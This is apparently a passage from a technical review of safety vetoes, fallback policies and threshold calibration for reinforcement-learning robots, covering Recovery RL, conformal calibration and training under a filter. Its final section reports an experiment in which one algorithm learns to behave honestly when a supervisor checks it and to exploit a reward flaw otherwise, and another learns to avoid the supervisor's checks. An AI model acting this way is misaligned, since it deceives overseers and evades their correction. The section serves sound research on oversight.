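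Replacement isn't always better, though. With the bag of Skittles, the robot stalled far less often with LatentCBF's corrections than with a full switch to the fallback.

### Stopping, or calling a person

Stopping is often a good choice for a slow robot arm, but it can cause an accident when a vehicle is moving fast. Suppose a car is on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The blocker wrongly vetoes a harmless lane change and brakes instead, slowing the car by 8 metres per second each second. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When the rear car starts braking, the front car is 12 metres per second slower and the gap has shrunk to 11 metres. The gap keeps closing at 12 metres per second, and the cars collide less than a second later.

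Braking can also fail when there is no other traffic. At 30 metres per second, the same car needs 56 metres to stop. If it brakes for an obstacle 40 metres ahead, it will hit the obstacle at about 16 metres per second, even though steering into a free lane might have avoided it.

Calling a person adds a delay. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, study robots that hand over control when their own action would probably differ too much from a human supervisor's. They measure the burden on the supervisor as

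$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers in either direction, $L$ is the time each one takes, and $D$ is the number of steps the supervisor spends in control. Ten interventions of two steps each cost $20L + 20$, while two interventions of ten steps cost only $4L + 20$. If a handover takes as long as 30 steps, the totals are 620 and 140. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) lets the supervisor set a limit on this burden in advance.

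Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it waits for a person to take over. This is reasonable for smoothing cloth, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres if the person needs five seconds. The car needs another fallback during that time.

### How Recovery RL works

A recovery policy can respond differently in each state. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues let it take over whenever the safety critic's score, $Q_{\text{risk}}$, is too high. The *recovery set* contains every combination of state and action whose score is above a threshold $\epsilon$:

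$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}} = \{(s,a) : Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) > \epsilon\}$$

If the task policy's proposal is in this set, the recovery policy acts instead. The system checks again at the next step, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes something outside the set. Because the system scores actions as well as states, it can switch before the agent enters a dangerous state.

The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so its score allows for later interventions by the recovery policy.

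Before the agent starts learning its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, the researchers repeatedly placed the agent at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with toy blocks, a simple controller moved the gripper towards a red block and added random noise near the block to make the block more likely to topple. These recordings don't have to show the agent succeeding at anything. In the block task, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions, or single steps, contained a violation. The critic and the recovery policy both keep learning while the agent practises its task.

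Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The *model-free* version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest critic score. The *model-based* version learns to predict what each action will lead to, then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},\, a_{t+i})$$

where $\hat s_{t+i}$ is the state it predicts $i$ steps ahead. It executes the first action and plans again at the next step. The horizon $H$ was between 5 and 15 steps, depending on the task.

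Learning by trial and error on a real robot is risky for a recovery policy because the policy operates close to failure. *SEVI* (2026) therefore trains its recovery policy only on recorded corrections.

### What the Recovery RL experiments found

The researchers tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In two tasks, the agent steered around obstacles in open space. Two others took place in a maze, and in one of these the agent saw only images. In the last two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, and in one of these a second arm moved through the workspace. The researchers also ran three trials on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. The robot used an overhead camera and had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles.

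They measured performance as

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

counted over the whole of training. They report that Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times the ratio of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot. The simulated comparisons included five earlier approaches to safe learning, but the robot comparison included only one of these and an agent without constraints.

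All the methods that used a safety critic trained it on the same data, so the simulated results give some evidence about how best to use its score. Recovery RL, which uses a separate recovery policy after a veto, did better than a version of SQRL, which draws another action from the task policy. This is evidence for a separate recovery policy, although SQRL also trained its task policy differently.

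The ratio is a reasonable measure when violations are a nuisance, such as spilled milk, but it is less suitable when they are catastrophic. An agent with 199 successes and 9 violations scores 20, while one with 14 successes and no violations scores 15. If a violation could injure someone, only the second agent would be acceptable. The score is also unstable when violations are rare, because the first violation halves it.

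Both recovery policies did well in the navigation tasks. In the block tasks, the model-based version clearly beat the earlier methods, but the model-free one did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning helps compensate for errors in the critic. One mistaken low score can mislead the model-free policy, whereas a plan needs low scores over several steps to be chosen.

Performance in the block task was much worse without training on recorded failures beforehand. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after that initial training did less harm. The system still performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, but not with fewer. If the smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18. That is encouraging for anyone who has to collect failures on a real machine, but the only failure in this task is a block tilting by at least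 15 degrees. A robot that can fail in many ways would probably need more examples.

### Accidents while the recovery policy is in control

The supplement to Recovery RL reports how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
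| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the ordinary maze and the simpler block task, the critic had nearly always warned of danger before the violation, so more accurate detection at the moment of impact would have prevented few of these accidents. The agent needed either an earlier warning or a better way to escape the danger.

These figures don't show whether the recovery policy chose badly or the alarm came too late, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count both as failures of recovery. They suggest calling a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. A supervisor would help if the policy chose badly, but not if the alarm came too late for any action to prevent the accident.

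On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had missed the danger every time. This was the only physical test in the table, and the robot relied on camera images. The result is a reason not to assume that critics can reliably detect danger.

One way to tell late alarms from poor recovery is to test the fallback separately. *SAC-Loco* (2025) does this for a four-legged robot by starting it in potentially dangerous states, running the fallback, and recording whether the robot recovers. A critic is trained on those outcomes, so its score reflects what this particular fallback can do, and that score determines when to switch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) similarly counts a state as recoverable if a backup policy can, with high probability, return the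 system to a known safe set within a fixed number of steps.

An unreliable recovery policy can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery policy took over during training whenever a simulated robot left a predefined range of heights and tilts. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7 per cent of these interventions ended in a fall. If each intervention carries that risk independently, a robot that needs eight of them has a 52 per cent chance of falling. The fall rate per intervention was more than 40 times lower on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a plane.

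Daneshmand and colleagues compared an agent without any recovery policy with an adapted version of Recovery RL. The adapted version reduced the average number of falls during training from 3,899 to 1,298 on HalfCheetah, but increased it from 37,600 to 51,987 on Ant. They explain that the agent kept returning to unsafe states, the recovery policy kept failing, and the agent never learned to avoid those states by itself. Their own method had 866 falls on Ant, mainly because the task policy learned to imitate successful recoveries. The adapted version of Recovery RL used the fixed safe range instead of a learned critic, so these figures don't measure how the original would have performed.

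### Returning to the start

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a fallback to return the agent to where it began. Their *reset policy* earns a high reward in states close to the starting state. The system also learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which predicts how well the reset policy will do after a proposed action. If

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability of getting back. A person resets the environment only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

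This approach gives a low value to anything the agent can't undo, such as falling off a cliff or pushing an object out of reach, so it needs no list of dangers. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the agent can go further.

In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a puck to a target, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another simulated task, an agent learned to run on top of a cliff with about a tenth of the resets and a higher final reward than under ordinary training, where it wasted much of its time at the bottom of the cliff waiting to be reset.

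Like a safety critic, the method can learn about a danger only from failures. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

Many useful tasks, such as cutting vegetables or gluing parts together, also can't be undone, but the method assumes that the agent can return from at least one state where the task is complete. Even when a return is possible, it may waste time, so Thananjeyan and colleagues chose to steer back only as far as a nearby safe state. A real robot would also need to recognise from noisy sensors that it was back at the start.

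### Switching back and forth

A recovery policy and a task policy can alternate rapidly, each reversing the other's actions, which is called *chattering*. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the task policy proposes an action that scores 0.21. The recovery policy backs away, and the next proposal scores 0.19. The task policy then moves forward until its proposal scores 0.21 again.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes the same pattern in filters that use a model of the system. Chattering makes the movement jerky and can also undermine the filter's safety guarantee. Engineers may not have included such rapid command changes when they measured the system's behavior, so the model's error can exceed what the filter allows for. The paper proposes making the filter look further ahead.

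A simpler remedy is to use two thresholds. The recovery policy might take over when the score rises above 0.2 and hand back control only when it falls below 0.1. Engineers call the gap a *hysteresis band*. Hoque and colleagues use one for handovers between a robot and its supervisor. Across three simulated tasks, their method needed an average of 60 per cent fewer handovers than an earlier one with a single threshold. Their method also compared the robot's proposals directly with the supervisor's actions to decide when to hand back control, so the second threshold may not account for the whole improvement. The supervisor in those tests was a trained algorithm that could respond immediately. A wide band keeps the recovery policy in control for longer, which can leave the task unfinished.

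Two thresholds don't help if the same situation recurs after the fallback takes the agent to safety. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to travel down a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. Two of the three filters tested sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached its goal.

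The third filter, called gatekeeper, simulates what would happen if the task policy continued for a time $T$ and the fallback then took over. It looks for the longest time that works:

$$T^* = \max\{T \in [0, T_H] : \text{task policy for } T\text{, then fallback, stays safe}\}$$

The simulated run must also end in a place where the robot can stay safe. If $T^*$ is above zero, the task policy stays in control. One of the other two filters tested only switching at the next update, a tenth of a second later. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass, and then reached the goal.

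The same difference appeared on a simulated motorway. The car's own lane was clear, the next lane contained a moving obstacle, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane on the far side. The other two filters started this unnecessary lane change, while gatekeeper let the car continue straight.

However, gatekeeper can let the robot enter a stretch where an immediate switch to the fallback would fail, if the filter predicts that a later switch will work. This is dangerous if the prediction is wrong. In the hallway, the filter predicted as much as 10 seconds of motion before the switch, and a learned world model could accumulate large errors over that time. Kim, Menon and colleagues also point out that all three filters depend on the quality of the fallback and the accuracy of the model.

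### Planning for recovery before a veto is needed

Looking further ahead improves the timing of a switch, but the task policy still chooses its actions without accounting for the fallback. Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *RAYA* that by the time a filter intervenes, the task policy may have used up the thrust or tyre grip needed for recovery. They also object to an abrupt handover to a separate recovery policy. Their system accounts for recovery when it first chooses an action.

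RAYA works with a planner that predicts the system's motion and chooses the best sequence of commands within fixed limits. It adds two learned parts. A neural network predicts the lowest safety margin the system will reach over a short period, and the planner tries to keep that prediction $\hat h$ above a minimum $\tau$:

$$\hat h(x) + s \ge \tau, \qquad s \ge 0$$

Here $x$ is a predicted state and $s$ is the amount by which the plan may fall short of the minimum. The planner incurs a penalty proportional to $s^2$, so it avoids a shortfall when it can but still produces a plan when it can't. The second learned part changes the planner's priorities as the margin shrinks. For example, a drone in strong wind can drift off its path to leave more thrust for staying upright.

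The researchers tested this on a simulated drone in strong wind and a simulated car on slippery patches. The table shows the share of runs in which the vehicle avoided failure:

| Controller | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Learned margin applied after planning | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Learned margin inside the planner | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| RAYA (margin inside the planner, adjustable priorities) | 40.8% | 48.7% |

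Moving the margin inside the planner helped a little. For the car, adjusting the priorities produced most of the improvement. Even with RAYA, more than half of the runs failed, because the tests included conditions in which recovery was barely possible.

The difference was much larger on a real 35-gram drone. Mahajan and colleagues flew it in the airflow from two fans, either with a 3-gram attachment or with the command to one motor reduced by 40 per cent. RAYA completed all ten flights, although in one the drone touched the floor before recovering. The three other controllers each failed all ten of theirs. One of these used the learned margin to correct commands after planning, but no permitted command could deliver the correction in 93.2 per cent of its attempts with the attachment and 97.9 per cent with the weakened motor.

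This is strong evidence that a correction after planning can come too late, but the experiments didn't include a learned recovery policy like the one in Recovery RL. RAYA also needs a planner with explicit goals whose priorities it can change. A task policy that is a single neural network has no such priorities, and the researchers leave learned task policies to future work.

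## Setting the threshold and estimating how many dangers slip through

A fallback can help only if the veto triggers in time, which depends on the threshold. Suppose four dangerous actions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and four safe ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 gives one miss and no false blocks. Catching the last dangerous action requires a threshold below 0.3, which also blocks the safe actions that score 0.6 and 0.4. Reducing both kinds of error would require a score that better separates dangerous actions from safe ones.

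### Choosing a threshold

If the score were the true probability $p$ that an action is catastrophic, the best threshold would follow from the costs. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss, $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, is greater than the expected cost of a false block, $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. The threshold is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

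If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false block, the veto should block anything with a probability above 0.001.

Learned scores are rarely accurate enough for this. Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle of rice 50 times. A world model trained only on camera images put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that spilled rice, so a veto with a threshold of 0.2 would have allowed those movements.

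Builders therefore usually set the threshold by trial and error or from labelled examples. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false blocks, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This produces a cautious blocker that the agent can work with, but it doesn't measure how many catastrophes the blocker will miss. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tied their threshold to the failure rate in the previous round of training, so it tightens only after failures occur.

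### What a test without misses proves

The obvious way to estimate the miss rate is to test the veto on catastrophes held out of training. The Pong overseers labelled only 120 catastrophes, including those used for training. Suppose all 120 had been available for testing and the blocker had caught every one.

A veto with a true miss rate $p$ catches $n$ independent catastrophes in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

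$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 120 catastrophes, it gives an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on the miss rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

Whether 2.5 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. The trained Pong agent did so about once in 100,000 frames. Over 100 million frames that makes 1,000 attempts, of which about 25 could get through.

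Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 held-out catastrophes without a miss. If one observation in 166 is a catastrophe, collecting that many at the Pong overseers' speed would take about 111 hours. If only one in 100,000 is, it would take more than seven years of continuous watching. A single miss would raise the number required to about 4,700.

Even a miss rate of 0.1 per cent leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Reducing that chance to about 5 per cent would require a miss rate of 0.005 per cent. Demonstrating that rate would take 60,000 catastrophes, or about 92 days of continuous labelling at the more favourable rate.

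The calculation assumes that the catastrophes are independent. If an agent pushes towards a forbidden zone for ten steps in a row, the overseer's ten labels test the blocker on only one situation. If the 120 labels came from 12 such episodes, the data might rule out only miss rates above 22 per cent. Using one catastrophe from each episode avoids counting the same situation repeatedly.

### Conformal calibration

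A builder can also choose an acceptable miss rate first and let the data determine the threshold. *Conformal calibration* does this with a set of catastrophes that played no part in training the model. It works as follows:

1. Compute the danger score of each of the $n$ calibration catastrophes and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. For a target miss rate $\delta$, calculate $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
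3. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold $\tau$, and block every action that scores $\tau$ or higher.

With 120 catastrophes and a target of 2 per cent, $k$ is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the next catastrophe comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The veto misses it only if it ranks among the lowest $k$, so

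$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta$$

The argument holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is, but it requires $k$ to be at least 1. The lowest possible target is therefore $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.8 per cent for 120 catastrophes. A target of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 catastrophes.

That is only a third of what the rule of three requires, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, point out that the true rate for any one set can be above or below the target and follows a known distribution. In the example with 120 catastrophes, the average miss rate is 1.7 per cent, but about 31 per cent of such sets would produce a veto that misses more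 than 2 per cent, and one in 20 would produce one that misses more than 3.9 per cent. A builder who uses the lowest of the 120 scores as the threshold can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 2.5 per cent, the same figure the rule of three gives.

Some methods use scarce failures more efficiently. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch simulated drone flights and stop each one that looked unsafe. Their system raises an alarm when the drone's state is close to one of the states where the person stopped a flight and far from the safe ones. It sets the alarm distance by comparing the stopping states with each other, so it needs no separate calibration set. With 25 stopped flights, it can guarantee an average miss rate of just under 4 per cent.

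The guarantee applies to whole flights, which helps in choosing a target miss rate. If one flight in ten becomes unsafe, and the operator accepts one unsafe flight without an alarm per 1,000 flights, the miss rate can be at most 1 per cent. But an alarm counts as a success even if it comes at the moment when the person would have stopped the flight, which may leave too little time to recover.

Conformal calibration doesn't limit false blocks. A model that assigned random scores would still meet a 2 per cent target for missed dangers by blocking about 98 per cent of all actions, safe or not.

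Kim and colleagues show that a veto with a better model can block fewer harmless movements without letting more spills through. They calibrated two vetoes on the 50 rice spills, both with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. One used only camera images, and calibration set its threshold at a spill probability of 0.02. The other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, and its threshold was 0.24. Each veto then allowed a spill in 14 per cent of 50 trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only veto allowed 18 per cent of the movements and the veto with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent.

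### When the calibration data no longer apply

The conformal guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration catastrophes and the new one is equally likely. This fails if the dangers met in deployment differ in kind from those used for calibration. If a veto misses 5 per cent of familiar dangers and all dangers of a new kind, and one danger in ten is new, it misses 14.5 per cent of dangers overall.

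Feldman and colleagues tested this with simulated drones that could hit obstacles on either side of a room. When the calibration data included crashes on both sides, the miss rate stayed near the 5 per cent target, even if the proportions changed later. When the data included crashes on only one side, the miss rate rose as crashes on the other side became more frequent.

Using the veto can also change which dangers occur. In another experiment, an unmodified flight planner crashed in 52 per cent of runs. When Feldman and colleagues barred the planner from the region their system had flagged, it still crashed in 32 per cent of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles, where the flagged region had gaps. Lowering the target miss rate, which enlarges the region, did little to reduce crashes. A version that used the original planner until an alarm, then steered towards a previously recorded safe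 flight, crashed in 14 per cent of runs.

Tabbara and colleagues calibrate twice. The first calibration sets the threshold. They then freeze the whole system, including its fallback, run it from new starting states, and calibrate again on the lowest safety margin from each run. The guarantee from the second calibration covers complete runs of the system that will be used, but it no longer holds if the task policy keeps learning.

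Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the filter predicts a safety value at each step and compares it with the value it computes after the next observation. It keeps a safety allowance based on how far past predictions were too optimistic. An error occurs when the latest prediction is too optimistic by more than the allowance. The filter then updates a number $\alpha_t$, which controls the size of the allowance:

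$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and $\lambda$ is the speed of adjustment. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger allowance and more caution. With a target of 0.2 and a speed of 0.05, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01, so the changes balance when one step in five is an error.

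This works without exchangeability, but it only controls the average error rate over a long period. With those settings and $\alpha_t$ starting at 0.2, the average after $T$ steps can differ from the target by up to $17/T$, so over the first 100 steps it could be 37 per cent instead of 20. The filter measures errors against its own learned safety values, so it won't detect a danger that those values consistently rate as safe.

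In a simulated driving task, the learned safety value was below zero for 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold, and for 20 steps with an adaptive threshold and a target of 10 per cent. These figures don't count actual collisions. Both filters were also very restrictive: the car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. Cao and Bansal use the same kind of adjustment to set the range of next states their filter considers.

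### How many false blocks are unavoidable

Kim and colleagues' two vetoes had different sensors, but even with the same camera, the encoder may discard information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proposes a way to measure the resulting false blocks before training a filter.

The method divides recorded steps into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a dangerous step. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ dangerous steps, the overlap is

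$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose one cell has 50 safe steps and no dangerous ones, a second has 30 safe and one dangerous, and a third has 20 safe and nine dangerous. The overlap is 50 per cent, because half of the 100 safe steps share a cell with at least one dangerous step.

The paper proves that this is the minimum share of safe steps that a filter must block if it makes one decision per cell and catches every dangerous step in the data. Such a filter has to block every cell that contains a dangerous step, along with all the safe steps in that cell. A filter that blocks those cells and no others reaches the minimum.

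The theorem doesn't cover most practical filters, which can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size, and would be zero for any encoder if every recorded step had its own cell. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but not for predicting false blocks.

The researchers compared three representations in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The position of the block varied and was visible only in the camera images. The fallback was to brake. For each representation, they trained the same kind of small classifier and calibrated it to accept 2 per cent of dangerous actions:

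| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Dangerous actions accepted | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 30.2% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 16.1% |

At nearly the same miss rate, the filter with the separate safety encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

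The advantage depended on how strict the target was:

| Target miss rate | Safe actions blocked, ordinary world model | Safe actions blocked, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The representation made no difference at a lenient target, but at the strictest target, the filter using the ordinary world model blocked two thirds of all safe actions.

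Lost information doesn't fully explain why safe actions are blocked. A classifier that received the exact positions and speeds from the simulator had all the necessary information, yet it still blocked 25.9 per cent of safe actions at the 2 per cent target, more than the classifier using the safety encoder.

The researchers then ran the filters with a planner that chose the ball's actions. The planner reached 72 per cent of reachable goals both without a filter and with the safety encoder's filter, compared with 39 per cent with the ordinary world model's filter. The ball touched a wall or the block in 48 per cent of runs without a filter, 7 per cent with the safety encoder's filter and 4 per cent with the ordinary one. The ordinary filter stopped the planner in most runs, which left fewer opportunities for contact. Calibration had used random actions, so its guarantee didn't extend to the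 planner's choices. The study covers only one environment and one world model.

### Meeting the target while missing one kind of danger

The same experiment shows that a low overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. The ordinary world model's filter accepted 1.8 per cent of all dangerous actions, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block. With the safety encoder, the figure was 2.9 per cent.

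To find out why, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The ordinary world model's filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116. The block was in the camera images, but the encoder hadn't kept it. The filter with the safety encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

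A filter like this can still meet the overall target if the kind of danger it tends to miss is uncommon in the calibration data. If the block accounts for 10 per cent of dangerous actions, missing 15.3 per cent of those adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In a maze with more blocks and fewer walls, the same filter would miss a larger share of dangerous actions.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of danger and use the lowest of the resulting thresholds. For overseers who disagree about what is unsafe, Feldman and colleagues similarly suggest giving each person a separate alarm region and raising an alarm if the drone enters either one. At a 2 per cent target, separate calibration takes at least 49 examples of every kind of danger, so it can't help with a danger that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

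## Training the task policy under the veto

Calibration assumes a fixed task policy, but in many systems the policy keeps learning while the veto is running. The veto then affects what the policy learns, and that learning changes which actions the veto has to evaluate.

### The altered transition rule

Without a veto, action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. With a veto, the task policy learns in an environment that follows a different rule:

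$$P_{\text{veto}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if the veto allows } a \text{ in } s \\ P(s' \mid s,a^{\text{fallback}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues write the rule for Recovery RL in this form. The reward changes in the same way, since the agent receives the reward for the fallback's action. If the veto works, the car turns away from a wall when the task policy steers toward it.

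*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a task policy can learn in the environment altered by the filter without losing performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a filter that never misses an unsafe action or blocks a safe one. All safe behaviour then remains possible, so the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment. The task policy needs no information about the filter, but the same filter must stay in place after training.

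Two filters, both with a learned fallback, were tested on a simulated car. The first relied on a learned safety value. Some accidents still happened with it, but fewer than with either of two baselines that had no filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as standing still. With this filter, there were no accidents in either of the two tasks across five random seeds. Task performance with both filters matched or exceeded the baselines. The second filter's safety result depended on having an accurate simulator and knowing that a stopped car was safe. A builder who has to learn a veto from limited data may not have these advantages.

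### Which action to record

The task policy learns from a log of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. After a veto, the builder can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the system executed.

Suppose a robot can go through a doorway fast or slowly. Going slowly earns a reward of 1. Going fast would cause an accident, so the veto always replaces it with "slow". The learning algorithm keeps an estimated value for each action, starts both at 2, and usually proposes the action with the higher value.

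| Action recorded after a veto | Learned value of "fast" | Learned value of "slow" | What the robot proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 2 | 1 | Fast |
| Proposed action | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Slow |

When the log records executed actions, "fast" never appears in it, so its value never changes and the robot keeps proposing it. If the log records proposals instead, both actions appear to earn a reward of 1, and only the penalty teaches the robot to prefer "slow". Without the veto, the robot trained on executed actions would have an accident almost immediately, while the one trained on proposals with the penalty would have one only when it tried "fast" as an experiment.

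The result also depends on the fallback. If the fallback stopped the robot and earned 0, recording proposals would teach the robot to go slowly even without a penalty. If a more skilful fallback earned 3, the robot would learn to propose "fast" to trigger it, and the penalty would have to exceed 2 to prevent this.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on a log relabelled with the actions it proposed instead of the actions executed. Otherwise, they argue, the policy may keep proposing the same unsafe actions because it never connects them with what follows. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded in the block-lifting task. The safety critic and recovery policy train on a separate log of executed actions because both must learn what each action physically does.

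Others, including the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommend recording the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a reward critic trained only on proposals generally assigns outcomes to actions that didn't cause them. The disagreement is partly about what the critic's value should mean. The critic needs executed actions to predict what happens if the robot goes fast, but it needs proposals to predict what happens if the robot proposes to go fast. Records of proposals are consistent as long as the veto stays the same.

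A critic trained on executed actions has no data about the proposals the veto always blocks. The builder can pass each proposal through the veto before the critic scores it, which makes the veto part of the policy instead of part of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare these two designs for filters that choose the nearest safe action. Both designs suffer from what they call *action aliasing*. If the largest safe steering command is 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal that 0.6 was closer to being safe.

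Aliasing did more harm when the veto was part of the policy, because the policy then loses the training signal that would move its proposals towards the boundary. With suitable remedies, this design matched or outperformed the other design in a range of environments. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the boundary is at 0.5, for example, a proposal of 0.9 is penalized four times as much as one of 0.6.

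The benchmark results in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also favour a penalty. Recording executed actions helped when the filter moved a proposal to the nearest safe action, but hurt training when the filter replaced the proposal. The paper suggests that a replacement differs more from the proposal, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it.

### How learning algorithms respond to changed actions

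Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the choice of learning algorithm matters too. In their experiments, the algorithms observed the executed action. They compared four:

- *Q-learning* values an action by assuming that the agent will take the highest-valued action next.
- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes that the next action will be one the policy proposes.
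- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the system actually executes.
- *Evolution strategies* try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward.

In one test, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked how its policy would behave in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent got −3. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

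| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploit | 3 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the place where the supervisor would intervene. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw when run in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they leave the flaw visible.

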